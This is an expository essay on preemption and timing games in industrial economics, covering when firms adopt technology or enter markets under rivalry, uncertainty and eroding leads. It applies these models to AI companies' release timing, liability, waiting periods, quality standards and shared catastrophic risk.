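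Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube (2001), in *Second-Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition*, found that expensive research restores the advantage of coming second. High costs make both firms stop improving their products and enter the market early. The follower then benefits more because the leader has only a brief monopoly and, since each firm enters only once, can never match the follower's better product. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube (2005), in *Innovation timing games*, found the same for new products, but found that for new production processes, coming second was an advantage at any research cost.

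### When the value can change

A firm that doesn't know what an investment will be worth has another reason to wait. Suppose a machine costs 100 and is equally likely to be worth 150 or 70, and the firm will learn which in a year. Leaving interest aside, buying now brings an average gain of 10. Waiting and buying only if the machine is worth 150 brings a gain of 50 half the time, or 25 on average. Economists call this chance to decide later a real option, by analogy with a financial option to buy a share. A rival makes the option less valuable. If the chance that someone else will take the whole opportunity during the year exceeds 60 per cent, the firm should buy now.

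*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000) models two firms racing for one patent whose value fluctuates. A firm that starts research succeeds at a random time. Suppose research costs 100, the hazard rate of success is 20 per cent a year, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and the patent's value fluctuates by about 20 per cent a year without a trend. By Weeds's formulas, a firm without a competitor would break even if it started research when the patent was worth 125, but would do best to wait until it was worth 233. With a competitor, the first firm starts at 131, so the threat of preemption removes nearly all of the margin above break-even that a firm would otherwise wait for. The second firm waits until the patent is worth 298.

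In other cases both firms wait even longer than a single firm would. Once one firm starts research, its rival is more likely to lose the patent by waiting, so the rival starts sooner too. If the rival would respond quickly enough, neither firm wants to start first. Two cooperating firms would start one project and add the other later if the patent became more valuable. Competing firms start their first project earlier than this if they race and later if they both hold back.

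More uncertainty makes a lone firm wait longer to invest, without limit. Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, found that when two firms invest one after the other, uncertainty can delay the leader only up to a point, and in some cases more uncertainty makes it invest earlier. This can happen because uncertainty makes the follower more cautious, which gives the leader more time alone in the market. Earlier models, including one by Huisman and Kort (1999), did not produce this result.

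Changing demand also makes it harder for firms to wait together. In the basic model the price only falls, so once the firms are past the dates at which they might race, they stay past them. But demand can rise and then fall. Steg (2016), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, shows that when firms hold out for an even better market, a drop in demand may return them to a level at which each wants to invest first. This risk makes waiting less attractive. Steg also finds equilibria that earlier writers overlooked, some of which may leave both firms better off.

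### Letting the other firm find out

A first adopter can also show everyone else whether the technology works. Hoppe adds this to Fudenberg and Tirole's model by assuming that nobody knows whether a new machine works until one firm buys it. The leader therefore risks paying for a useless machine, while the follower sees the result and buys only if the machine works.

Suppose the machine in the first example works with probability *p* and earns nothing if it fails. Following is then worth 4*p*, and leading in year *t* is worth *p*(100*x* − 12) − 100*x*², where *x* is again the present value of 1 received in that year. At its best date, the leader gets 25*p*² − 12*p*, which is more than the follower gets only if *p* is above 0.64.

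| Chance that the machine works | Unthreatened leader buys | First purchase under threat | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Year 6.9 | Year 2.2 | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | Year 9.2 | Year 5.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 65% | Year 11.2 | Year 10.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 60% | Year 12.0 | Year 12.0 or later | 1.8 at most | 2.4 at most |

Some of this delay would occur even without rivals, since any firm would want a lower price for a machine that might not work. But the threat of preemption also has less effect when the machine is less likely to work. It brings the purchase forward by 4.7 years if the machine is certain to work, by little more than a year if the chance is 65 per cent, and not at all if the chance is below 64 per cent.

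Below that point each firm wants the other to go first. One of them might accept the worse role and buy in year 12.0, but two identical firms have no obvious way to decide which. If both hold out, they enter what economists call a war of attrition, in which each side loses by waiting but gains if it outlasts the other. Hendricks finds that firms in this position wait too long, each trying to convince the other that it will never go first. Hoppe describes a model by Mariotti (1992) in which there is a chance that nobody ever adopts.

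Real races often combine a reward for speed with a chance to learn from others. An AI company, for example, might learn from a competitor's faulty release. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti cite research by Krieger (2021), which found that when a drug company abandons a project, rivals working with similar technology become more likely to abandon theirs, even though they now have less reason to fear losing the race. The rivals evidently take the exit as bad news about the technology.

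Waiting can also be profitable in itself until being last becomes dangerous. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) gives the example of two shops that still make money at the old retail price because they bought their stock before wholesale prices rose. The first to raise its price sends customers to the other, which earns more for a while but sells out faster and may disappoint buyers with empty shelves. In the model, each shop commits in advance to a date for raising its price, and in equilibrium it picks that date at random.

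The table compares the effects of these conditions on the first adoption.

| Condition | Effect on the first adoption |
|---|---|
| A third firm can adopt | Later in most of the examples, but earlier if two adopters earn almost as much as one |
| The rival may be unable to go first | Later, though often only slightly |
| Progress is secret | Later than if progress were public |
| Later products are better | No rush if the follower earns more, which may require expensive research |
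| The value of the investment fluctuates | Earlier than a lone firm would choose if the firms race, later if both hold back |
| The first adopter reveals whether the technology works | Later, and a waiting game if success is unlikely enough |

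## Theory: a leader who expects to be caught

In most of the models so far, both firms could adopt from the start. One change to the first example makes it fit an AI developer whose lead may end at any time. One firm can buy the machine whenever it likes, but its rival can't until it acquires the know-how, at some unknown date. From here on, "the leader" means the firm that starts with the know-how, whether or not it has bought the machine.

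### When to stop waiting

Let *V*(*t*) be what the leader gets by adopting in year *t* while it is still ahead, *F* what it can expect once the rival has caught up, and *h* the hazard rate of the rival catching up. If the leader waits a little longer, for a time *d*, and stays ahead, it gains *V*′(*t*)*d*, where *V*′ is the rate at which *V* is rising. But there is a chance *hd* that the rival catches up in the meantime, which costs the leader *V*(*t*) − *F*. Waiting pays as long as the gain exceeds the expected loss, so the leader adopts when

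*V*′(*t*) = *h*(*V*(*t*) − *F*).

Interest doesn't appear because *V* and *F* are both present values at year 0.

In the first example, suppose the leader's purchase reveals the technology. The rival can then follow whenever it likes, and it chooses year 16.1. *V*(*t*) is then the payoff from leading, 100*x* − 100*x*² − 12. If the rival catches up before year 2.2, the race to buy first leads to a purchase in that year. If it catches up later, both firms try to buy immediately. Each firm can expect 4 in either case, so *F* is 4 no matter when the rival catches up.

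Suppose the hazard rate is 20 per cent a year. In year 4, waiting raises *V* by 2.3 a year. The leader has 6.1 to lose, so its expected loss is 1.2 a year, and it waits because the gain is larger. By year 5 the gain has fallen to 1.3 a year and the expected loss has risen to 1.6, so the leader should already have bought. The gain and the expected loss are equal in year 4.8.

| Hazard rate per year | Average time until the rival catches up | Leader buys, if still ahead | Chance of still being ahead then | Leader's expected payoff |
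|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Year 6.9 | 100% | 13 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | Year 5.6 | 57% | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 5 years | Year 4.8 | 39% | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 year | Year 3.1 | 5% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 10 weeks | Year 2.4 | Almost none | 4.0 |

As the hazard rate grows, the leader's purchase date approaches year 2.2, the preemption date, when the first purchase would come if both firms could buy from the start. An eroding lead therefore moves the leader towards that date, but the leader buys close to it only if the lead erodes very fast.

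The table shows the latest dates at which the first purchase can happen. At a hazard rate of 0.2, the rival has a 36 per cent chance of catching up before year 2.2 and a 25 per cent chance of catching up between then and year 4.8, which sets off a scramble to buy. On average, the first purchase comes in year 3.5.

Hurrying also helps the leader only a little. At the same hazard rate, a leader that ignored the danger and planned to wait until year 6.9 could expect a payoff of about 6.3, compared with 6.9 if it hurried. Most of the drop in payoff from 13 comes from the risk of the rival catching up, which the leader can do little about. Even a modest reason to wait, such as a possible lawsuit over a faulty product, could outweigh the advantage of going early.

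The rule applies equally to a product that improves with testing. Suppose that a release is worth 100 to a developer today, that a month of testing would add 2, and that the release would be worth only 60 once a competitor had an equal system. The developer should release now if the hazard rate is above 2/40, or 5 per cent a month. If the competitor's arrival would cut the value only to 90, the threshold is 20 per cent a month. Two developers whose leads are eroding equally fast may therefore reasonably make opposite decisions. (None of this counts the harm to anyone else.)

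### Rivals who arrive unseen

This is an illustration, not a published model, and it assumes that the leader notices at once when the rival catches up. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) models a race in which neither player can tell whether the other has caught up. Its example is an academic who has a promising idea and finds that nobody has written about it, though someone else may already be working on it. Two players each get the idea at a random, secret time. The first to publish gets everything, and the value of publishing rises for a while as the idea matures.

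After a certain date, any player who gets the idea publishes immediately, because the hazard rate of the other player getting it exceeds the growth rate of its value. This is the rule above with *F* set to zero. Players who get the idea sooner hold it back and publish at varying dates. Each benefits if the other thinks it doesn't have the idea yet, but that becomes harder to believe as time passes. If ideas come very rarely, a player who has one waits for the best date, like Reinganum's first adopter. If ideas come almost immediately, competition eliminates the whole advantage of being first, as in Fudenberg and Tirole. In the illustration, these two extremes are years 6.9 and 2.2, respectively.

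Lambrecht and Perraudin (1999), in *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, derive a similar rule for investments whose value fluctuates. One of their examples is Wal-Mart, which in its early years opened stores in towns too small for a second discount retailer. Suppose that a project's profits have no trend but fluctuate by about 10 per cent a year, that the interest rate is 2.5 per cent, and that each 1 per cent rise in profits to a new high brings a 5 per cent chance that a rival will invest. By their formula, a firm without a rival waits until the project is worth 56 per cent more than it costs. A firm with one rival waits until it is worth 15 per cent more, and a firm with ten such rivals until it is worth 2 per cent more. Whenever profits reach a new high and the rival does not invest, the firm learns that the rival is waiting for higher profits than it had feared.

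### A laggard that can also move

The rival in the illustration can do nothing until it catches up. *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (Riedel and Steg, 2014) gives an example in which the rival can act before then, with a worse product. Two firms can each move into a new market. The first to move takes the new market, and the other keeps the old one to itself. One firm has better technology, which is still improving, and the other catches up at a constant hazard rate.

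With a discount rate of 10 per cent and a hazard rate of 20 per cent a year, their formulas allow a case in which the new market is worth 2.17 to the leader now, rising slowly towards 2.5 in present value. The new market is worth 1 to the laggard until the laggard catches up, and the old market is worth 1.2 to whoever keeps it. Under the stopping rule, the leader should move at once, because waiting a year adds about 0.03 but carries an expected loss of about 0.19.

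The laggard may also want to move early. If both firms wait until it catches up and then race to move first, it can expect 1.2 at that date. That is worth 0.8 today, less than the 1 it would get by releasing its inferior product now. Agreeing in advance on who goes first after the catch-up doesn't remove the incentive to move early. Together the firms could then expect at most 3.08, less than the 3.17 total of what each would get by moving first today, so at least one of them would rather move now.

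Riedel and Steg prove that in every equilibrium somebody moves before the laggard has caught up. In some equilibria the leader moves immediately. In others the laggard moves immediately with its inferior technology, while the leader stays in the old market. Equilibria where the laggard moves first seem less plausible because the leader has much more to gain from going first, but the model doesn't rule them out.

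This result is stronger than the one in the illustration, where a leader facing the same hazard rate still waits almost five years. That leader gains a lot by waiting because the price of the machine is falling fast, while Riedel and Steg's leader gains very little. In a model with two sources of uncertainty, Steg and Thijssen likewise find that a firm should invest before conditions reach the point where both firms would race, especially when that point is near.

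### When erosion is no reason to hurry

So far the rival's progress has not depended on what the leader does. Now suppose that buying the machine reveals the leader's secret completely, and that the rival can copy the machine the same day at no cost. The leader then earns only 4 a year however early it buys, so its payoff is 40*x* − 100*x*², which is highest in year 16.1. The leader has no reason to fear a rival that catches up sooner, because either firm could copy the other, so it waits until that year, more than nine years longer than if its lead were secure.

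The longer the rival needs to copy the machine, the earlier the leader buys it. With no other threat to its lead, the leader would buy in year 14.8 if copying took one year, in year 13.7 if it took two, and in year 11.5 if it took five. The leader adopts sooner if its lead will shrink anyway, but later if adopting is what lets the rival catch up. An AI developer faces both situations, since competitors do their own research and may steal its secrets before a release, but can study the system itself only afterwards. A short lead is therefore weak evidence of pressure to release unless we also know why it is short.

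Whether the leader hurries also depends heavily on what it expects to happen once the rival has caught up. In the second example, where both firms already earn 4 a year, a leader that buys alone can get at most 43.25. If it trusts the rival to wait with it until year 16.1, it can expect 44 even after losing its lead, so it has no reason to hurry. If it expects a race, being caught early leaves it with only 37, so it again has a reason to hurry.

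A lead can also be a lasting advantage instead of a head start. Suppose both firms in the first example can buy from the beginning, but the machine costs the rival 20 per cent more. In the usual equilibrium for such cases, described by Riedel and Steg, the stronger firm waits until the weaker one would be willing to go first, and moves then. Here the stronger firm buys in year 4.6, whereas the first purchase between equal firms comes in year 2.2. It gets 13.3 and the rival gets 3.3. If the rival had to pay 41 per cent more, the stronger firm could ignore it and buy in year 6.9. Rent equalization therefore depends on the firms being closely matched.

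### Will the rival keep chasing?

The stopping rule takes the hazard rate as given, but a rival must spend money to catch up and may decide that it isn't worthwhile. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983), any head start, however short, can make the rival give up.

Two firms are competing for one patent, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. The patent would repay one firm's research, but not the research of two firms that both continue to the end. As both gain experience, each gets closer to the point where it would profit by continuing even if the other never stopped. A firm that started a day earlier reaches that point a day earlier and will certainly stay from then on, so its rival, which would still lose money on average, has to quit. Both firms can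 foresee this, so the rival knows it can't outlast the leader and does best not to start, even though its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's.

This requires that the rival can never get ahead in experience and that the leader can see what the rival is doing. The four economists relaxed both conditions. In one version, the research has two stages, and a firm that is behind may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. Depending on the costs and the chances of success, the follower may give up at the start, compete for a limited time, or stay in unless the leader completes the first stage early enough.

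In another version, each firm learns of the other's moves one period late. Suppose the patent is worth 100, and in each period a firm can take one step towards it for 10 or two steps for 30. The leader is one step from the end and the follower is two. If both finish in the same period, the firm with more total research wins, and a coin toss decides a tie.

The follower can draw level only by taking two steps while the leader takes one. It would then have a 50 per cent chance of winning 100, at a cost of 30. The leader can prevent this by taking two steps itself, which gives it a certain 70. If the leader takes one step, it gets 90 if the follower quits and an average of 40 if the follower takes two steps. In equilibrium, both choose at random. The leader takes one step, and the follower quits, each with a probability of 60 per cent. The follower wins 12 per cent of the time, and its average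 winnings just cover its average costs.

A follower two steps behind gives up at once, and the leader then proceeds at a slower, cheaper pace. The leader hurries only when its lead is so small that the follower could erase it by speeding up before the leader notices. Halving the delay before firms see each other's work halves the lead needed to end the race, and with no delay, any lead is enough.

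Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, compares a secure leader to a boat that blocks the wind for those behind it and doesn't need to put on more sail. But he also reports simulations by Doraszelski (2003) in which a firm that is behind may work harder than the leader. If past research keeps raising the chance of a discovery, a leader that feels safe can coast on what it already knows, which gives the follower an opportunity to catch up.

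An AI company that is slightly behind a competitor may well stay in the race. Research is uncertain and partly secret, so the company could still overtake the leader. A follower in the first example also still gets 4, whereas the loser of a patent race gets nothing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds the danger to the public from the research itself, which these early models leave out.

### Protecting a position already held

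In 1982, Gilbert and David Newbery described another motive for a leader that already dominates a market to move early. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year, and somebody may soon patent a rival product that does the same job. If a newcomer gets the patent, each firm will earn 4. The patent is therefore worth 4 a year to the newcomer and 6 to the monopolist, so the monopolist will spend more to get it first, even if it never uses it. The monopolist has more at stake because two competing firms usually earn less between them than one monopolist.

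Gilbert lists the demanding assumptions behind this. Whoever spends most must be nearly certain to get the patent, and there must be no other way into the market. Stephen Salant objected in his *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) that a newcomer could sell the patent to the monopolist. The patent would then be worth as much to the newcomer as to the monopolist, so whichever firm was better at research would win the race.

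The motive can also reverse if the new product makes the old one obsolete. Suppose the new product would earn its owner 15 a year and leave the loser with nothing. A newcomer would gain 15 by inventing it, but a monopolist already earning 10 would gain only 5 if no newcomer is likely to succeed soon. Reinganum (1983) showed that the monopolist therefore invests less than the newcomer when discovery is a matter of chance. Gilbert adds that the monopolist may still invest more than twice as much if the old product remains a close substitute. An incumbent is thus most eager to preempt when the new technology threatens its profits without greatly increasing what it could earn.

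A dominant firm might have to preempt repeatedly, like the single adopter in Riordan and Salant's *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology* (1994), which ends up with no profit. Customers gain nothing either, because the price stays at the level of the other firm's old costs. Riordan and Salant expected this result to hold quite generally, but Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning's *The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments* (2015) found that it requires technology to improve on a predictable schedule, the firms to take turns deciding, and the time between turns to be vanishingly short. If any one of these conditions fails, the gains from new technology are no longer completely wasted. Typically, the firms overtake each other, and customers get a lower price each time. The firms still tend to invest too often, but in the examples that Iskhakov and colleagues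 computed, the median equilibrium achieved more than 95 per cent of the possible gain to society.

Rules that reduce the reward for going first can slow such races. Riordan (1992), in *Regulation and Preemptive Technology Adoption*, found that limits on prices and market entry often delay adoption, to the public's benefit. These limits can also discourage one firm so much that the other adopts first, and sooner than it would have without them. Riordan applied this to American cable and telephone companies, which were then deciding when to install optical fibre. He argued that whether to let telephone companies into the cable business depended on how much better their technology would be.

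## Theory applied to AI: when competing companies deploy

The leader in the last section risked only its own profit by moving early. An AI company that releases a system too soon may also cause an accident and have to pay for some of the damage. A release also shows whether the system is safe, so a competitor may benefit from letting another company take the risk first. Recent models of AI release dates include these dangers, but they reach different conclusions about whether danger slows a race.

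### Test first or release first

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two companies over two periods. Each company has a new AI system that may be unsafe. It can release the system in the first period, or spend that period testing and release in the second if the test finds nothing wrong. A safe system earns a profit for as long as it is on the market. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as it is released, and the company withdraws it and pays for part of the damage. If only one company releases early and both systems are safe, that company keeps more than half of the market in the second period.

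Suppose that the market is worth 100 a period, that each system has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, and that a catastrophe costs the company responsible 450, or half of that if both companies are on the market. Tests are perfect, and a company that releases before its rival keeps 65 per cent of the market. A company that releases alone in the first period has an expected profit of 80 and an expected liability of 90, so it loses 10 on average.

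In the second period, it benefits from its early start only if both systems are safe. It then has 65 per cent of the market instead of 50. If its own system is unsafe, it earns nothing in that period whether it released early or tested. If only the rival's system is unsafe, it has the whole market either way. As a multiple of one period's profit, the gain from early entry is therefore

δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(*k* − ½).

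Here δ is the weight on the second period (1 in this example), λ is the chance that a system is unsafe, and *k* is the early company's share of the market. The correlation ρ is 0 if the two systems' faults are unrelated and 1 if the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. The first bracket is the chance that the company's own system is safe, and the second is the chance that the rival's is safe too. If the faults are unrelated, the gain is 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.15, or 9.6, which is slightly less than the loss of 10. If the systems share their faults, the gain is 12, which is more than the loss.

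The table gives each company's total payoff in these two cases and in one where tests miss some faults.

| Case | Both wait | One releases early: its payoff, and the other's | Both release early | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated faults, perfect tests, early share 65% | 48 | 47.6 and 38.4 | 43 | Both wait, or both release |
| Shared faults, perfect tests, early share 65% | 40 | 42 and 28 | 35 | Both release |
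| Shared faults, tests catch 92%, early share 52% | 33.1 | 31.6 and 38.4 | 35 | Both wait |

With shared faults and perfect tests, each company does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. So both release early and get 35 instead of the 40 they would each get if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

If the faults are unrelated, a company that expects its rival to wait will wait too. But if it expects the rival to release, it does better to release as well, because the two then split the first period's loss and it avoids being left with 35 per cent of the market. So both may release only because each expects the other to, even though both would be better off waiting. The paper attributes this outcome to the fear of missing out. As with joint late adoption in the 1985 model, the companies can reach the better result only if they trust each other to wait.

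Similar systems make the race worse because they are more likely to be safe together, and a company gains from starting early only in that case. Choi and colleagues think this matters in AI because developers adapt many systems from a few underlying models. But by their formula, similarity can multiply the gain from early entry by at most 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the chance that each system is unsafe. The gain therefore rises by at most 25 per cent if λ is 20 per cent, and by about 1 per cent if λ is 1 per cent. Companies that are confident their systems are safe would race about as hard even if the systems had nothing in common.

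### More danger, less racing

In the last row of the table, being first is worth little and testing can miss a fault. Because the systems share their faults, both companies would learn what they need to know from a single early release. Together they would earn 70 if at least one of them released early, compared with about 66 if both waited. But the company that went first would bear all the risk, so neither releases early. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. The firms in Hoppe's model had the same problem with machines that might not work.

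Which of these distortions can occur depends on how likely a system is to be unsafe. The paper calculates the ranges for a liability equal to one period's profit, with both periods weighted equally. Below a 50 per cent chance that a system is unsafe, an early release pays for itself within the first period, so even cooperating companies would release at once. If an early company keeps 80 per cent of the market, a race to the bottom can occur between 50 and about 62 per cent, and insufficient entry is the typical problem between 62 and 73 per cent. Above 73 per cent, neither company releases early, whether or not they cooperate. These percentages are high because the liability is low. With a liability of 450, as in the example, an early release stops paying for itself at a risk of 18 per cent.

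The order makes sense. As the risk rises, an early release costs more in expected liability, and there is less chance that both systems will be safe and the early start will pay off. Getting ahead of the rival then stops being worthwhile, but the two companies together may still gain from learning by release. At still higher risks, they don't gain even from that. (Within each range, the distortion occurs only for some combinations of test accuracy and similarity. The map also assumes that companies avoid races driven only by the fear of missing out, which can occur in the middle range as well.)

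These distortions are measured against the companies' joint profit. If a catastrophe would do enough damage to other people, and the two periods count equally, the public is best off when both companies wait. Insufficient entry then hurts only the companies, while a race to the bottom hurts the public as well. Learning by release is also useful only if a company can withdraw a dangerous system before it does further harm.

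Liability can correct part of the problem. A company should pay for the same share of its system's harm as it receives of the benefit. For example, if customers gain 3 for every 1 of profit, the company receives a quarter of the benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm. The companies' joint interest then matches the public's, but each company may still want to deploy before the other. In the example with shared faults and perfect tests, only a liability above 520 would prevent the race. Choi and colleagues also suggest supporting open models, which would reduce the value of being first, and giving academic researchers more computing power, which would make systems more varied. These two aims may conflict, since companies that build on the same open model will share its faults. Where these measures aren't enough, Choi and colleagues favour direct, risk-based regulation such as the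 European Union's AI Act.

### A disaster that hits both sides

Danger restrains companies in that model because whoever causes a catastrophe bears the loss. In David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two competitors race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people can. The first to deploy it wins everything, but a catastrophe would hurt both equally, whichever caused it.

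Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of deploying, *p* the chance that the system is safe, and *D* the damage that a catastrophe would do to each competitor. The payoffs are

- Going first: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Coming second: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The difference is *pV* − *I*, which doesn't contain *D*, so the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice between going first and coming second.

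Suppose that winning is worth 100, deploying costs 10, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and each side would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Going first is worth −130 and coming second is worth −200, so each side would rather deploy than let the other do it, although both would get 0 if neither did. Going first is better than coming second if winning is worth more than 12.5, but it is better than nobody deploying only if winning is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If each side would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, the top of the range rises to about 2,500 and the bottom stays at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore makes it more likely that a race will leave both sides worse off, but it doesn't make either side more careful.

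The algebra is correct, but it compares deploying today with letting a rival deploy an equally dangerous system today. Holding back therefore can't lower the total risk. Yet the same model assumes that safety improves with research time, so a rival that deployed later would have a safer system. If *p*′ is the chance that the rival's later system is safe, the advantage of going first becomes

*pV* − *I* − (*p*′ − *p*)*D*,

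and the catastrophe matters again. In the example, *pV* − *I* is 70. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000, a competitor should hold back if this lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 7 percentage points. If it would cost 10,000, a reduction of 0.7 points is enough. Far from dropping out of the decision, a very large shared danger would dominate it as soon as waiting bought even a little safety.

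The formula also covers benevolent preemption, where *p*′ is lower than *p* and the last term becomes a reason to hurry. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In the example, a developer that thinks its rival's system is 5 percentage points more likely than its own to cause a catastrophe has another 50 to gain by going first. The worse it thinks the catastrophe would be, the more it hurries. Tan also argues that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise people's estimate of *D*. But by the formula, a higher estimate could slow the race or speed it up, depending on whether each side expected the other to use extra time to make its system safer.

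The cancellation is most plausible at the end of a race, when each side knows that the other is ready to deploy, but it doesn't explain why they reached that point. If both sides wait, each gets 0, which is more than either can get by going first, so a side that trusts its rival to wait will wait too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this point about states racing to build superintelligence. It calls the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race even if it were sure that the other would not. Models of how fast states develop AI support this view. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides exceed the advantage of being first, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*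 (Root, 2026) finds that risks which build up over time could have a similar effect.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues model the choice of whether to start a race, whereas the competitors in his model are already in one. The distinction is fair, but it means he assumes that the rival is determined to deploy.

### Making the winner pay, or share

Tan proposes two remedies. One is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys, so that it doesn't cancel out. It must equal the damage to both sides, or 2,000 in the example, to make a competitor as cautious as the public interest requires. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, and there might be nobody left to collect, so Tan suggests that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In his equations, a developer pays the liability only if its system turns out to be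 unsafe, so the deposit would work more like a fine for breaking a safety standard.

The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause", in which developers promise to give away part of any exceptional profits. In the example, the side that comes second would have to receive about 49 per cent of the prize for the race to stop being premature for the two sides together. Even if each side lost only 100 in a catastrophe, the necessary share would be 40 per cent. The shares are this large because fear of catastrophe does not restrain the competitors in this model, so sharing has to remove almost all of the advantage of winning.

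Inspections could also let a developer that is ahead safely take time to test, if it could verify that its rival was far from being able to deploy. But Tan warns that inspections might also show the rival that it was about to lose, and the rival might then deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Riedel and Steg's laggard faces a similar temptation to move early with an inferior product.

### Do waiting periods backfire?

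A government could also regulate the release date directly, but Qi (2026) argues in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that this can easily go wrong. In Qi's model, two companies each develop a system that gets better and safer with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first to release permanently gets 70 per cent of the market, and the other gets 30 per cent. In the main example, a company without a rival would release at year 2.4, when the system had reached 91 per cent of its potential quality. The best date for society is slightly later, at year 2.64. The preemption date is year 0.38, when quality is only 32 per cent of its potential.

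Qi concludes that both companies release at the preemption date. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model only one firm moves then, and the same should be true here, because a company whose rival releases at that date does better to wait about two years. Suppose the whole market would be worth 100 today to a company with a perfect system. If both companies release in year 0.38, they split the market and each gets about 15. If one of them waits until year 2.4 instead, it gets about 21, because its much better product more than makes up for its smaller market share.

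Once we correct the equilibrium, the model predicts widely spaced releases. Qi takes November 2025, when four companies released leading models within two weeks, as striking confirmation that rivals release together. Under the corrected model, something else would have to explain that cluster, such as the competition for second place that Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler found among three or more firms.

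Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period lowers quality. Suppose a company must announce that its system is ready, then wait ten weeks without changing it while a regulator examines it. According to Qi, competition keeps the release date at year 0.38, so companies announce ten weeks earlier and freeze their systems at a quality of about 17 per cent instead of 32.

The freeze does not have this effect in Qi's own model. A ten-week wait delays income equally for the first company to announce and for the follower. Both payoffs fall by about 2 per cent, so they are still equal at the same date. The first company therefore still announces in year 0.38, and the public gets a system of the same quality ten weeks later. In the appendix proof, Qi derives this equation but then gives the earlier date as its solution.

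If companies can keep improving their systems while they wait, the first announcement comes ten weeks earlier, but it only reserves a release date. The company keeps working until year 0.38 and releases a system of the same quality as it would have without the rule. Qi says that quality would rise in this case, but it would rise only if the waiting period were longer than the 0.38 years of development that the race would have allowed anyway. Early announcements therefore occur only when companies can keep improving their systems, in which case they do no harm.

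A freeze could still lower quality if a company had to release by a fixed date regardless of the rules, for example to bid for a government contract, because it would have to stop work ten weeks sooner. Qi cites China as a real example of a waiting period. Generative AI services there have had to pass a security assessment before release since August 2023, but Qi acknowledges that nobody has established whether this lowers their quality.

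Waiting periods may also give people time to prepare, a benefit that Qi's model leaves out. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* considers systems that can help both attackers and defenders. Stronger liability encourages more defence, but attackers who expect weaknesses to be repaired hurry to exploit them first. If defenders get access first, stronger liability can encourage defence while attackers still lack access.

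### Standards, taxes and competitors

Qi prefers a minimum standard of quality, which a company can't satisfy by announcing early. If the standard required the quality a system reaches in year 2.64, both companies would release then. Each would get about 36, compared with 21 in the race, so both would have reason to welcome the rule. A tax equal to the harm each release does would help less. It would move the preemption date only to year 0.78, because being first would still be worth a lot.

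A standard requires someone to measure quality and safety, and Qi notes that the European Union has struggled to write the technical standards for its AI Act. A standard that nobody can define precisely may amount to a delay. American states with laws on the most powerful models have mostly set less demanding requirements. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A US Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would come closer to a minimum standard.

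Qi also finds that more competitors make the first release earlier. With three companies, the two followers get 15 per cent of the market each, so coming second is worth half as much and the preemption date moves from year 0.38 to year 0.17. A third firm had the opposite effect in most of the earlier examples. The result differs here because the first company keeps 70 per cent of the market however soon the others follow.

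The case of unequal companies is closer to the question of a shrinking lead. Qi argues that a company that develops faster than its rival will race harder. But like the stronger firm in the last section, it can wait until its rival would be willing to go first. If the rival improves its system half as fast, that happens in year 0.62, compared with year 0.38 if both develop equally fast. The faster company can use the extra time to release a better system, with a quality of 46 per cent instead of 32. It loses this extra time if the rival learns to develop just as fast.

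### What the first company wins

In these models, how early companies release depends mainly on the prize for being first. In Choi and colleagues' model, the first company gets a larger share of the later market, but only if both systems turn out to be safe. In the example with unrelated faults, the race disappears if that share is below 58 per cent. In Qi's model, the first company keeps a fixed share for ever, even if its rival later releases something much better. The preemption date is year 1.05 if that share is 55 per cent, year 0.38 if it is 70 per cent, and about a month after the start if it is 90 per cent. In Tan's model, the winner takes everything, so the prospect of coming second gives companies no reason to wait.

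Choi and colleagues give several reasons why being first might be valuable in AI. Users supply data that improves the product, a company can use its best model to build the next one, and switching is a nuisance for customers. They also cite Hagiu and Wright (2025), who argue that the advantage from data may be weak if rivals can get similar data or if additional data soon stops helping. OpenAI overtook Google, which shows that an early lead in AI need not last. This is weaker evidence about Tan's prize, because he assumes a system powerful enough to stop rivals from ever catching up, and nobody has yet released one.

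## Theory applied to AI: how fast companies advance under a shared danger

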